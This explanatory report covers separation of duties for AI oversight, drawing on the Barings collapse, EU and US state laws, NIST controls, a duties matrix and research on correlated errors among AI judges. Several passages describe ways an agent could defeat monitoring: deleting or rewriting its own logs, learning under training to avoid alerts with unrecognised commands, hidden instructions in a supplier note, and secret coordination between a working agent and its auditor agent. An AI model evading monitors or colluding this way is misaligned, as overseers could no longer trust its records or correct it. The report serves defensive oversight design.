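# Separation of duties in AI assurance: independent monitors, read-only telemetry and tamper-evident evidence

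## What separation of duties means and why AI oversight uses it

Separation of duties, which accountants often call segregation of duties, means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can both carry it out and hide or approve its own errors or misconduct. The practice began in bookkeeping and banking, and security engineers later applied it to computer systems. In AI oversight, it means that the developer (the people and teams that build, train, change or run an AI system) does not also control the monitoring of that system, the record of what it did, or the judgement on whether it behaved acceptably.

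Payment approval is a simple example of separation of duties. One clerk enters a transfer of £40,000 to a supplier, a second clerk checks the entry against the invoice and releases the money, and neither login can do both steps. Banks call this maker-checker approval, or the four-eyes principle. The first clerk can still mistype the amount or invent the supplier, but the bad payment goes out only if the second clerk is careless or complicit. Larger organisations divide the work further, into authorising a transaction, holding the asset, keeping the record, and reconciling the record with the asset (for example, counting the cash against the ledger). Splitting the work adds a second salary and some delay. A small firm that can't afford this usually relies on a weaker check, such as having a manager read the log afterwards.

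Approval happens before the event, while monitoring, internal audit and external assurance happen during or after it, and people often confuse these three. A monitor is software or people that watch a system during training, testing or use, and raise alerts. Internal audit is a department of the same organisation that periodically examines whether the controls work, including the monitor. It reports to the board, not to the managers whose work it examines. External assurance comes from an auditor, a person or body outside the organisation that checks a stated claim against evidence and issues a reasoned opinion on whether it holds, for readers who cannot check it themselves. The distinction matters because a monitor might raise sensible alerts for a year while receiving only half of the traffic. The alerts would not reveal the gap, but an auditor who compared the monitor's intake with an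 independent count would find it.

### Barings Bank

The standard case of missing separation is Barings, a London merchant bank that failed on 26 February 1995 because of trading losses at Barings Futures Singapore, a subsidiary run by Nick Leeson. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), his superiors had authorised only arbitrage between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges, which means buying a contract on one exchange and selling the matching contract on the other to profit from a small difference in price. A trader who does this holds no large bet on the direction of the market, so managers in London thought the business was low-risk. Leeson was in fact betting heavily. By early 1995 his bets included one on a rise in the Nikkei index of Japanese shares, and the index fell.

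A trading firm normally has a front office, which strikes the deals, and a back office, which confirms them with the exchange, books them and settles the cash. The back office is the checker to the trader's maker. Leeson had charge of both. Kong, in *Collapse of Barings*, dates to 3 July 1992 the opening of an account numbered 88888, whose original purpose was to hold trades that inexperienced staff had made in error. Leeson used it for his own unauthorised trades, and by the end of September it held losses of S$8.8 million. (Kong puts his appointment as general manager in June 1993, where the British government's account has him in the post from 1992.)

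Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, reported the official inquiry's findings to Parliament in July 1995. The hidden loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and stood at £827 million after the collapse (Hansard, 1995). Closing out the remaining positions brought it to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, against group capital of roughly £350 million.

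A futures exchange demands deposits, called margin, from anyone whose positions lose value, and Leeson met these demands largely with money from London. Clarke told the House that London sent the money with no independent check on the requests. Managers there seem to have believed that they were lending more than £300 million to clients, although those clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. London's own payment records therefore held evidence of the losses that Leeson could not alter, but nobody reconciled them with his trades.

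Barings was warned as early as March 1992, when James Bax, the managing director in Singapore, wrote in a memo that he feared "setting up a structure which subsequently proves disastrous", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Barings Brass Apparently Knew of Risky Investments* (1995). In August 1994 the bank's internal auditors described an "excessive concentration of powers" in Leeson's hands. Hansard records that they recommended he give up the back office and that Barings did not act on this. The auditors had softened their advice by also accepting that, for want of senior back-office staff, the general manager "must continue to take an active role" in both offices, according to their report as quoted in The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal*. The external auditor, Coopers & Lybrand Singapore, judged the subsidiary's controls satisfactory.

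In January 1995 an auditor found a discrepancy in the accounts, which Leeson explained with an invented transaction and a doctored payment statement. According to Kong, a settlements clerk seconded from London found another discrepancy on 23 February and asked Leeson about it. Leeson left the office and fled the country that night, and his colleagues found account 88888 the next day.

Missing separation does not explain all of this. The inquiry listed "clear segregation of duties" among its five lessons for management, but the others included understanding the business and acting quickly on audit findings, and the inquiry chiefly blamed individuals who had not done their jobs. The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings* reported that Singapore's inspectors accused Bax and Peter Norris, the chief executive, of playing down the January discrepancy, and that both men denied it. The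 inspectors also pointed out that once Leeson had gone, Barings staff needed only hours to find an account that had supposedly escaped management for three years. This is good evidence that the concealment depended on Leeson's control of the books, though it fits equally well with the inspectors' view that managers had chosen not to look. The Singapore exchange also questioned Barings about the size of the positions in January, but it took the bank's assurances at face value, and a check adds very little when it relies on the word of the party being checked.

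### The three lines model

Large organisations often organise their checks using the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. The current version replaced the institute's earlier paper on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. Management is the first line. It owns the risks and is responsible for designing and operating the controls. The second line, made up of risk management and related functions, advises, oversees and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line and gives the board independent assurance and advice. The structure has not changed since the 2020 version. Internal audit reports directly to the governing body in that version, according to the Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020). The 2020 version also shortened the model's name from "three lines of defence".

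The new statement allows the lines to overlap. A chief audit executive may take on second-line work if safeguards protect the audit function's independence, and the institute's newsletter, *Tone at the Top* (2026), adds that independence "does not mean complete isolation". Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from a vendor of risk software, objects that safeguards do not fully solve the problem of self-review, in which auditors judge something they helped to shape. This objection is probably stronger for AI than elsewhere, because if only a few people in a company understand how its agents work, management will want those people to both build the monitor and audit it.

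In an invented firm of 200 engineers, coding agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day. A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task step by step, and each request it makes to run a command, edit a file or fetch a web page is a tool call. The program that runs the agent, called the harness, passes these requests to tools and usually writes the log. The engineering teams that deploy the agents are the first line and own the risk that an agent does damage. The second line is a security or risk team that sets rules for the agents and runs the monitor. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the monitor receives everything it should and reports to the board.

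Maker-checker approval of every call is impractical at this volume. If all 200 engineers did nothing else for eight hours, they would have less than six seconds for each call. The firm can require human approval for a few dangerous actions, such as a change to the live customer database, but has to rely on monitoring and records for the rest.

### Why the developer should not check itself

Incentives are the most familiar of the four reasons. A developer usually wants the system to ship. Barings' auditors recorded a similar conflict when they warned of Leeson's dual role and observed in the same report that profitability could hold up "if Nick Leeson is retained as long as possible". Suppose a team lead at the example firm earns a bonus for finished features and also sets the threshold at which the monitor raises an alert. Whenever alerts delay work, the lead has a reason to raise the threshold,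 and can do so without being dishonest because each change can look sensible on its own.

A developer with no such motive still brings the same assumptions to the check as to the work. For example, an engineer may forget about the package installer and believe that the agents' sandbox, the closed environment in which they run, has no route to the internet. That engineer will neither block the route nor write an alert for it. Similarly, managers in London who thought of Leeson's business as riskless arbitrage did not question its extraordinary profits, which the inquiry thought should have looked abnormal to them.

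Anyone who can alter the record can defeat any later check, however independent the checker is. Gleeson and Eisenhammer (1995), in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank*, drew on confidential documents from the bank's administrators and reported that Leeson had given staff standing instructions to shred one copy of the record for account 88888 and hand him the other. At the example firm, an engineer with administrator rights on the log server can likewise delete the logs from the hour in which an agent wiped a customer table.

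The last reason is that the party being checked may adapt to the check. When Barings sent its group treasurer to Singapore in October 1994 to question Leeson about his trading, Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London, according to Gleeson and Eisenhammer. An AI system can adapt through training, without anything like a plan. If developers penalise an agent each time the monitor raises an alert, training favours whatever raises no alert. That will include good behaviour, but it may also include making the same forbidden download with a command the monitor does not recognise. This risk is the main argument for keeping monitors out of the training process.

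Moving the check to another team in the same company does much to reduce shared assumptions but less to correct incentives, since both teams answer to the same chief executive. Renaming a department solves neither the incentive problem nor the record problem, so independence is better treated as a matter of degree.

### When the party watched is an AI agent

Separation of duties was developed for employees, and AI agents differ from employees in ways that affect how it works. An agent may hold credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens) that often belong to the engineer who started it. The log then records the agent's actions under the engineer's name, and the agent has whatever control the engineer has over the log server. If the harness runs on the same machine and under the same user account as the agent's commands, the agent can also edit the file where the harness records the agent's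 actions. An agent with the right file permission can delete records with one command, without the obedient staff Leeson needed to get rid of paper. This can happen without bad intent, for example when an agent writes a script to free disk space and the script deletes the logs along with everything else.

A second agent is not automatically an independent party, either. If the firm has one copy of a model write code and another copy approve it, the copies have separate logins but the same training, and may well miss the same flaw. The maker-checker rule assumes that two clerks fail more or less independently, so the firm would have to measure how often the copies miss the same flaws before relying on that assumption.

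Deterrence is also weaker with AI agents. A clerk tempted to cheat risks dismissal or prison, and a Singapore court sentenced Leeson to six and a half years. Nobody can threaten an agent in a comparable way, so the arrangement has to rely on what the agent's credentials permit. But an agent's access is easier to restrict. Taking access away from a senior trader means a fight with someone who brings in money, as Barings' managers evidently felt, whereas a coding agent doesn't need a login to the log server and works just as well without one.

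The example firm therefore has these questions to answer:

- Who may do what? The firm has to decide which people and which agents may change the agents' code, the monitor's rules and the stored log, and whether anyone may hold more than one of those powers.
- Where does the monitor sit? It could belong to engineering, to a separate security team or to an outside body, and somebody has to decide who can switch it off.
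- What does the monitor read? Its telemetry, the stream of data that a running system gives off about what it does, could come from the harness or from a point the agents cannot reach. The monitor's access should be read-only, so that it can receive data but cannot change the agents or their records.
- How does the firm keep its records? A later investigator should be able to tell whether someone altered one entry in a day's million, or left it out.
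- How does the firm test all this? One way is to have someone delete an hour of the log on purpose, without warning the people who run the monitor, and time how long they take to notice.

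## What laws and standards require

Few laws yet address these questions, and most that do would not apply to the example firm. The European Union's logging rules depend on an AI system's purpose and usually do not cover coding agents. The new American state laws apply mainly to companies that train the largest models, whereas the firm only uses one. The firm could become subject to requirements through a customer's contract, work in a regulated industry or a new use for the agents. Its model supplier may also have duties that the firm does not.

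### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its detailed requirements only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and border control. An AI system is also often high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift. Some duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

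*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot a risk or a substantial modification of the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out which events are relevant.

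Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance notes, also states. Each party must keep only the logs under its own control, so a deployer that rents an agent may have nothing to keep because the logs are on the supplier's servers. Six months is also short for an investigation into concealment. When Leeson's account 88888 was discovered, it had existed for more than two and a half years, but six months of records would have gone back only to late August 1994.

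None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The amendment is in force, according to its EUR-Lex entry. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For AI in machinery, the Commission must add matching requirements, including the retention duty in Article 19, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

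The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. The component's purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and the recitals exclude AI that only assists users or automates work. That exclusion would ordinarily cover the example firm's coding agents. However, Annex III also covers AI that employers use to evaluate their workers, and the firm's monitor records information about engineers because the agents work under their names. If the monitor is an AI model, it could become a high-risk system if a manager started to rank engineers by their agents' alerts.

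Article 75a of the amended Act gives a stronger power to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI, according to a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). The Office may order companies under its direct supervision to retain all the data and documents it considers necessary, and a company that disobeys faces a fine. However, the Office can't recover logs that nobody kept. It may also appoint independent outside auditors to help it monitor compliance. These auditors don't depend on the company for their next contract, which removes part of the incentive problem.

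### The EU code of practice and the logging standards

Providers of general-purpose models have had separate obligations under the Act since 2 August 2025. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool, gives them one way to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers of the most advanced models.

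Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring risk, and for providing assurance about it, which comes close to the three lines model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they also submit a safety report before release, covering their risk analysis, their mitigations and any external evaluations. A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already passed assessment, or if it searched for evaluators early and found none who were qualified. External evaluation tests how a model behaves, so a model could do well in it even if the company kept poor records of what the model's agents did in daily use.

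Two standards should eventually supply some of the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Neither is binding by itself. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform with the matching parts of the Act, but following a draft does not give a provider that presumption.

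Other drafts deal with agents more directly. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examined several that were current in September 2026. One, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, requires audit records to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. Its seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but omit the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. At the example firm, a log could meet that minimum and show that an agent had edited a file without showing which one. Zhao notes that a draft of this kind creates no legal duty.

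### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has the firmest rule on outside audits so far. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets that definition, whichever is later.

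The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must address the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result.

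The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe the information reviewed. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to fall under the audit rule, and up to $3 million for each later one.

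For separation of duties, the largest gap is that the Act does not require developers to keep operational logs. It sets how long a developer must keep the auditor's report but lets the developer decide how long to keep the supporting evidence. The audit's stated scope also does not cover Section 15, which requires developers to report incidents, in most cases within 72 hours. An auditor could examine the framework's procedures for handling incidents, but the Act does not require an opinion on whether the developer reported every incident. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Act does not define "internal controls", although every audit report must include a detailed assessment of them.

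It is also unclear who will do this work. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute describes a profession that does not yet exist. The Act calls for both generally accepted auditing standards, which accountants have, and demonstrated competence, which AI safety specialists are more likely to have. Illinois may let developers comply with a federal law instead, provided that law's audit and reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent.

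### California, New York and the White House accord

California has begun to regulate AI auditors before settling what they must do. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that a group of experts will recommend in November whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. The group will also consider whether to set standards for an adequate audit.

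Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state assembly who worked on both laws, sees a conflict of interest in how evaluators earn money. Some evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with bond rating before 2008, when sellers of bonds could shop for a favourable rating. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea the developer Anthropic has also endorsed. Her objection applies to Illinois too, because a developer that can't pay contingent fees for a particular opinion can still choose a more lenient firm the next year.

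Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law demands one. This is a reason to specify carefully what the auditor must examine, but hardly one to leave audits voluntary, since a company that does the minimum under a legal duty would probably do less without one.

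New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Malackowski and Malackowski group it with California's earlier legislation because both states require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois added a requirement for an annual independent audit, which neither New York nor California had.

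The only federal commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so no court could order a signatory to let the auditor in.

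### General security controls and certification

The most specific text on separation of duties is older than any of these AI laws. It is control AC-5, "Separation of Duties", in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. Federal agencies must use the catalogue, and it applies to many contractors through their contracts. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it needs to keep apart, then set access rights to match. NIST's explanation gives the example that people who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. For the example firm, this would mean that the engineer who grants agents their credentials has no administrator rights on the log server.

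Control AU-9 requires the organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and to alert named staff when it detects any of these. Optional additions include keeping the log on a physically separate system, requiring two people to approve a deletion, and limiting chosen administrators to read-only access. An organisation could adopt all of them and still have an incomplete log, because AU-9 protects records that already exist. Another control, AU-12, covers the creation of records and lets the organisation choose which components generate them.

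ISO/IEC 42006 requires the bodies that certify a company's AI management system to be impartial. A certificate therefore offers some assurance about the certifier's relationship with the company and about the company's management processes, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular log is accurate. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, object that the professional codes treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. They find similar vagueness in 2026 British guidance on AI in the public sector, which recommends testing by people independent of the project team but doesn't specify how independent they must be or how much a log can prove.

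### What finance has required for longer

American bank supervisors set limits on self-review before AI agents existed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the risks of the quantitative models that banks use to price loans or estimate losses. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7, said that the people who validate a model should generally not be those who developed or use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Developers could do some of the validation if an independent party then reviewed their work critically.

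Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get the model changed. The supervisors thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Influence is easy to overlook when setting up an AI monitor, but a separate team with good data and no bonus at stake achieves little if engineering can ignore its findings. A bank should work from the text its supervisor currently applies, but the three conditions are a useful test for other firms too.

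Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep some records for six years and many others, including business communications, for three. Until the SEC amended the rule in 2022, broker-dealers that kept records electronically had to store them in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. They may now keep a full audit trail instead. The trail must show every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, and allow the broker-dealer to recreate the original record.

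Under the same amendment, a broker can appoint one of its own senior executives to give regulators its electronic records if the broker does not. Previously, a third party with access to the records had to undertake to do this. The change saves money and spares brokers from giving an outside company access to their systems, but the person who must produce the records in a dispute may now work for the firm under investigation.

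### Who must write the log

Zhao gives an invented case that shows why it matters which component writes a log. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation and the mail gateway recorded delivery, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval. Anyone who read only the agent's log would conclude that the email had been properly approved. Article 12 of the AI Act would not prevent this, since it requires automatic recording but does not specify which component must do it.

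The other instruments also leave open who must write the log of an AI agent's actions. The Illinois Act requires no operational log, Rule 17a-4 specifies what a broker must preserve, and NIST's controls let each organisation select the components that generate records. The example firm could therefore let the harness write the only record and still meet the logging rules that are likely to apply to it. The firm would have to decide for itself whether to add a second writer, a component outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same events.

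| Status | Instrument | Whom it binds | Main requirement | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Binding law | Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit; report kept for the period of deployment plus five years | 1 January 2028 |
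| Binding law | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verification organisations and evaluators | Standards and a registry for auditors | Signed September 2026 |
| Binding law | New York RAISE Act | The largest AI developers | Published safety framework and incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Binding law | SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Records kept for three or six years, in unalterable storage or with a full audit trail | In force; audit-trail option added in 2022 |
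| Standard or guidance | NIST SP 800-53, AC-5 and AU-9 | US federal agencies; others by contract or choice | Separated duties and protected logs | In use |
| Standard or guidance | ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Impartial certification | In use |
| Standard or guidance | ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Nobody directly | Detail on logging | prEN 18229-1 is a draft |
| Standard or guidance | SR 11-7 | US banks | Model validation independent of development and use | Issued 2011 |
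| Voluntary promise | EU code of practice | Signatories that provide the most advanced models | Assigned responsibility for risk; external evaluation, with exceptions | Published July 2025 |
| Voluntary promise | White House accord | Six technology companies | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 |

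## Dividing the duties and grading independence

A firm separates duties by listing them and marking the pairs that no single party may hold. The University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties (SOD)* gives the test as whether one party could both commit and conceal an error or fraud in the normal course of its work.

### Which duties to keep apart

The list for AI agents is longer than the bookkeeper's four duties:

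- Build: write the agents' prompts, settings and harness.
- Approve changes: let a change go live, whether to the agents themselves or to code that an agent wrote.
- Operate: start the agents and give them tasks and credentials.
- Watch: run the monitor and set its alert thresholds.
- Keep the log: administer the server that stores the records.
- Hold the keys: control the secret signing keys that show a record is genuine.
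- Investigate: find out what happened after an alert or an accident.
- Judge: conclude whether the arrangement worked, and tell the board.
- Stop the system: switch agents off or withdraw their credentials.

Nine duties make 36 pairs, and the same test applies to each pair. If someone who keeps the log but holds no signing keys deletes an entry, others can tell from the signatures that something changed. Someone who keeps the log and also holds the keys can rewrite the entry and sign the new version. An operator who also runs the monitor can raise the alert threshold for their own agents. The same people can build and operate a system as long as others approve and monitor it.

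An engineer who starts a coding agent and then approves its code is checking work they commissioned and probably steered, so somebody else has to approve it.

Stopping an agent is an unusual duty because the firm wants many people to be able to do it. A needless stop wastes a few hours of work, whereas a late one may lead to the loss of the customer database. Only the auditor should lack this power, since an auditor who decided when to stop an agent would later have to judge their own decision. Restarting an agent counts as a change and needs approval.

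The example firm could fill in its matrix like this:

| Duty | Holder | No party may combine it with | Substitute for a small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The engineering team that uses the agent | Approve, watch, log, keys, investigate, judge | None needed if the other duties have holders |
| Approve changes | An engineer on another team who did not start the agent | Build, operate, log, keys, investigate, judge | A manager reviews routine changes weekly; irreversible ones still wait for a second person |
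| Operate | The engineering team that uses the agent | Approve, watch, log, keys, investigate, judge | None needed; builders may operate |
| Watch | Security team | Build, operate, log, judge | An outside monitoring service |
| Keep the log | IT department, which does not use the agents | Everything except stop | An outside storage service that lets engineers add and read entries but not delete them |
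| Hold the keys | Security team | Build, approve, operate, log, judge | A director or the company's lawyer |
| Investigate | Security team, or an outside firm if the monitor missed the event | Build, approve, operate, log, judge | A manager who did not build or run the agent |
| Judge | Internal audit | Everything | A yearly review by an outside firm |
| Stop the system | Engineering, security and IT | Judge | Everyone on the team |

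This version forbids 24 of the 36 pairs. It needs at least five parties, because building, approving, keeping the log, holding its keys and judging all conflict with one another.

A matrix of job titles can look correct even when the permissions are wrong. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, which reproduces NIST's text on separation of duties, warns that violations can span several systems. At the example firm, an engineer might have no account on the log server but control the cloud account that server runs in. The firm should fill in the matrix again using what each login can do.

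The matrix of duties also needs rows for agents, because an agent that runs with an engineer's credentials holds every duty the engineer holds. The monitor needs its own matrix because it is also software that someone builds and changes.

### When the team is too small

Small offices have long had trouble separating duties. UCLA's *Segregation of Duties (Preventive & Detective)* requires detailed supervisory review wherever a small department cannot separate its functions. The University of Missouri System adds system-to-system reconciliation and audit trails that show who started a transaction, when, and what it changed. The University of Colorado (2008) considers such substitutes less desirable than separation because they generally work only after the transaction is complete.

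This delay matters most when an action can't be undone. A manager who reads yesterday's log can reverse an agent's bad edit to a source file, but can't recall customer data that the agent sent to an outside address. A team with only one spare person should therefore have that person approve irreversible actions.

All of these substitutes also depend on a log that nobody has altered. A manager who reviews the log every Friday won't see entries that an engineer deleted on Thursday. A company of three people should therefore separate log-keeping first, which is also one of the cheapest duties to move outside the company.

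### Three axes of independence

The matrix shows whether two duties have different holders, but not how different those holders are. Suppose internal audit at the example firm buys an agent to read the million daily tool calls, and this agent runs on the same model as the coding agents. The matrix would show two separate parties, although both may overlook the same things.

Ghanem and Al-Bander deal with this by grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes:

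| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model family and version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider that controls the logs |
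| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Nobody unnoticed after an outside witness has a checkpoint, but the provider could have recorded a falsehood to begin with |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component, or a fixed check that anyone can repeat; a separate route to the data | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware that produced the record |

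If a vendor will not disclose which model it uses, the middle axis scores at most 1. The evidence grade is the grade of the weakest record the opinion relies on, so one editable spreadsheet can lower the grade of an otherwise well-protected file. Each record must also specify what it covers, because a valid signature on a partial reading does not verify the missing part. A named person must issue the opinion, though an AI system may gather evidence.

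The scale doesn't fit every firm neatly. An internal audit department that reports to the board is in the same organisation as engineering but has a different reporting line. Ghanem and Al-Bander give ordinary internal audit a 1, which seems a little harsh for a department with real access to the board.

### Why the lowest grade counts

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, on the argument that weakness on any one axis is enough to produce an undeserved favourable opinion. An auditor under the company's control may approve whatever the company wants, an auditor that shares the system's blind spots may miss what the system missed, and altered evidence can support a false conclusion. For example, an auditor appointed by a regulator would get 3 for control, but would get 0 on the other two axes if it used the audited company's own model and relied on the agent's account of itself. The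 overall grade would then be 0, whereas an average would be 1.

This is persuasive as a warning against averages but weaker as a way to rank audits, because it assumes that a 2 on one axis is about as good as a 2 on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that nothing guarantees this. Splitting one level of a single axis into two would change the overall grades of some audits, even though the audits themselves had not changed.

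### The mathematics of shared blind spots

Suppose an agent misses a fault with probability p, and an AI auditor misses it with the same probability. If the two misses are unrelated, both happen with probability p². Correlation, written ρ, measures how far they go together, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for misses that always coincide. It equals the covariance divided by the variance. The covariance here is Pr[both miss] − p², and the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p is p(1 − p). Rearranging gives:

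Pr[both miss] = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the agent and the auditor each miss 10 per cent of faults (p = 0.10), 1 per cent of faults get past both when ρ is 0, and 5.5 per cent when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 1, 10 per cent get past both, because the auditor catches none of the faults the agent misses.

Correlation also limits the value of extra auditors. The average of n unrelated judgements has variance p(1 − p)/n. If each pair of judgements has correlation ρ, this variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number of auditors is the number of unrelated ones whose average would vary just as much:

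n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred auditors are worth slightly less than two.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether nine models from seven families make independent errors. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time.

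Ghanem and Al-Bander take Kohli's result as roughly two independent votes. Solving 2 = 9/(1 + 8ρ) gives a mean correlation ρ of about 0.44. Kohli reports 2.18 votes and a mean correlation of 0.391, so the higher correlation comes from rounding 2.18 down to 2.

Other panels have produced similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels, 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families, so changing vendor helped, but much of the correlation remained. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat better result, with ten judges worth 3.51 independent votes, but also found that changing family does not eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more on wrong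 answers. Buying the best model from each of two vendors may therefore give a firm less independence than it expects.

These panels labelled or compared pieces of text, and none of them audited an agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat the step from such panels to audits as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### What a same-family audit would find

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's example, an agent matches invoices to orders, and internal audit checks it with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. Among the kinds of fault that this conventional audit could detect, it would find and report only 5.9 per cent of those the first agent missed.

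The calculation uses the beta-factor model, which reliability engineers apply to backup parts that fail together, such as two pumps on one power supply. Beta is the share of an auditor's misses that have a common cause with the system's misses. The calculation needs three inputs: a miss rate of p = 0.10, a beta of 0.90 for two agents from one family, and a probability of 0.6 that an internal team reports what it finds.

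1. The common cause makes both agents miss a fault with probability 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09.
2. When the common cause is absent, each agent misses a fault with probability (0.10 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09), or about 0.011.
3. Both therefore miss with probability 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011², or about 0.0901.
4. Given that the first agent missed a fault, the second also misses it with probability 0.0901/0.10, or 90.1 per cent. It catches the other 9.9 per cent.
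5. The team reports six in ten of those, and 0.6 × 9.9 per cent is 5.9 per cent.

Out of 1,000 faults that the first agent missed, the second would catch 99 and the team would report 59. More copies of the same model would hardly help, because the common cause makes them all fail at once.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same method to four kinds of fault: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, a log that an operator rewrote, and secret coordination between the two agents. The table shows two of these and the worst result across all four. The grades are listed in the order control, shared components and evidence.

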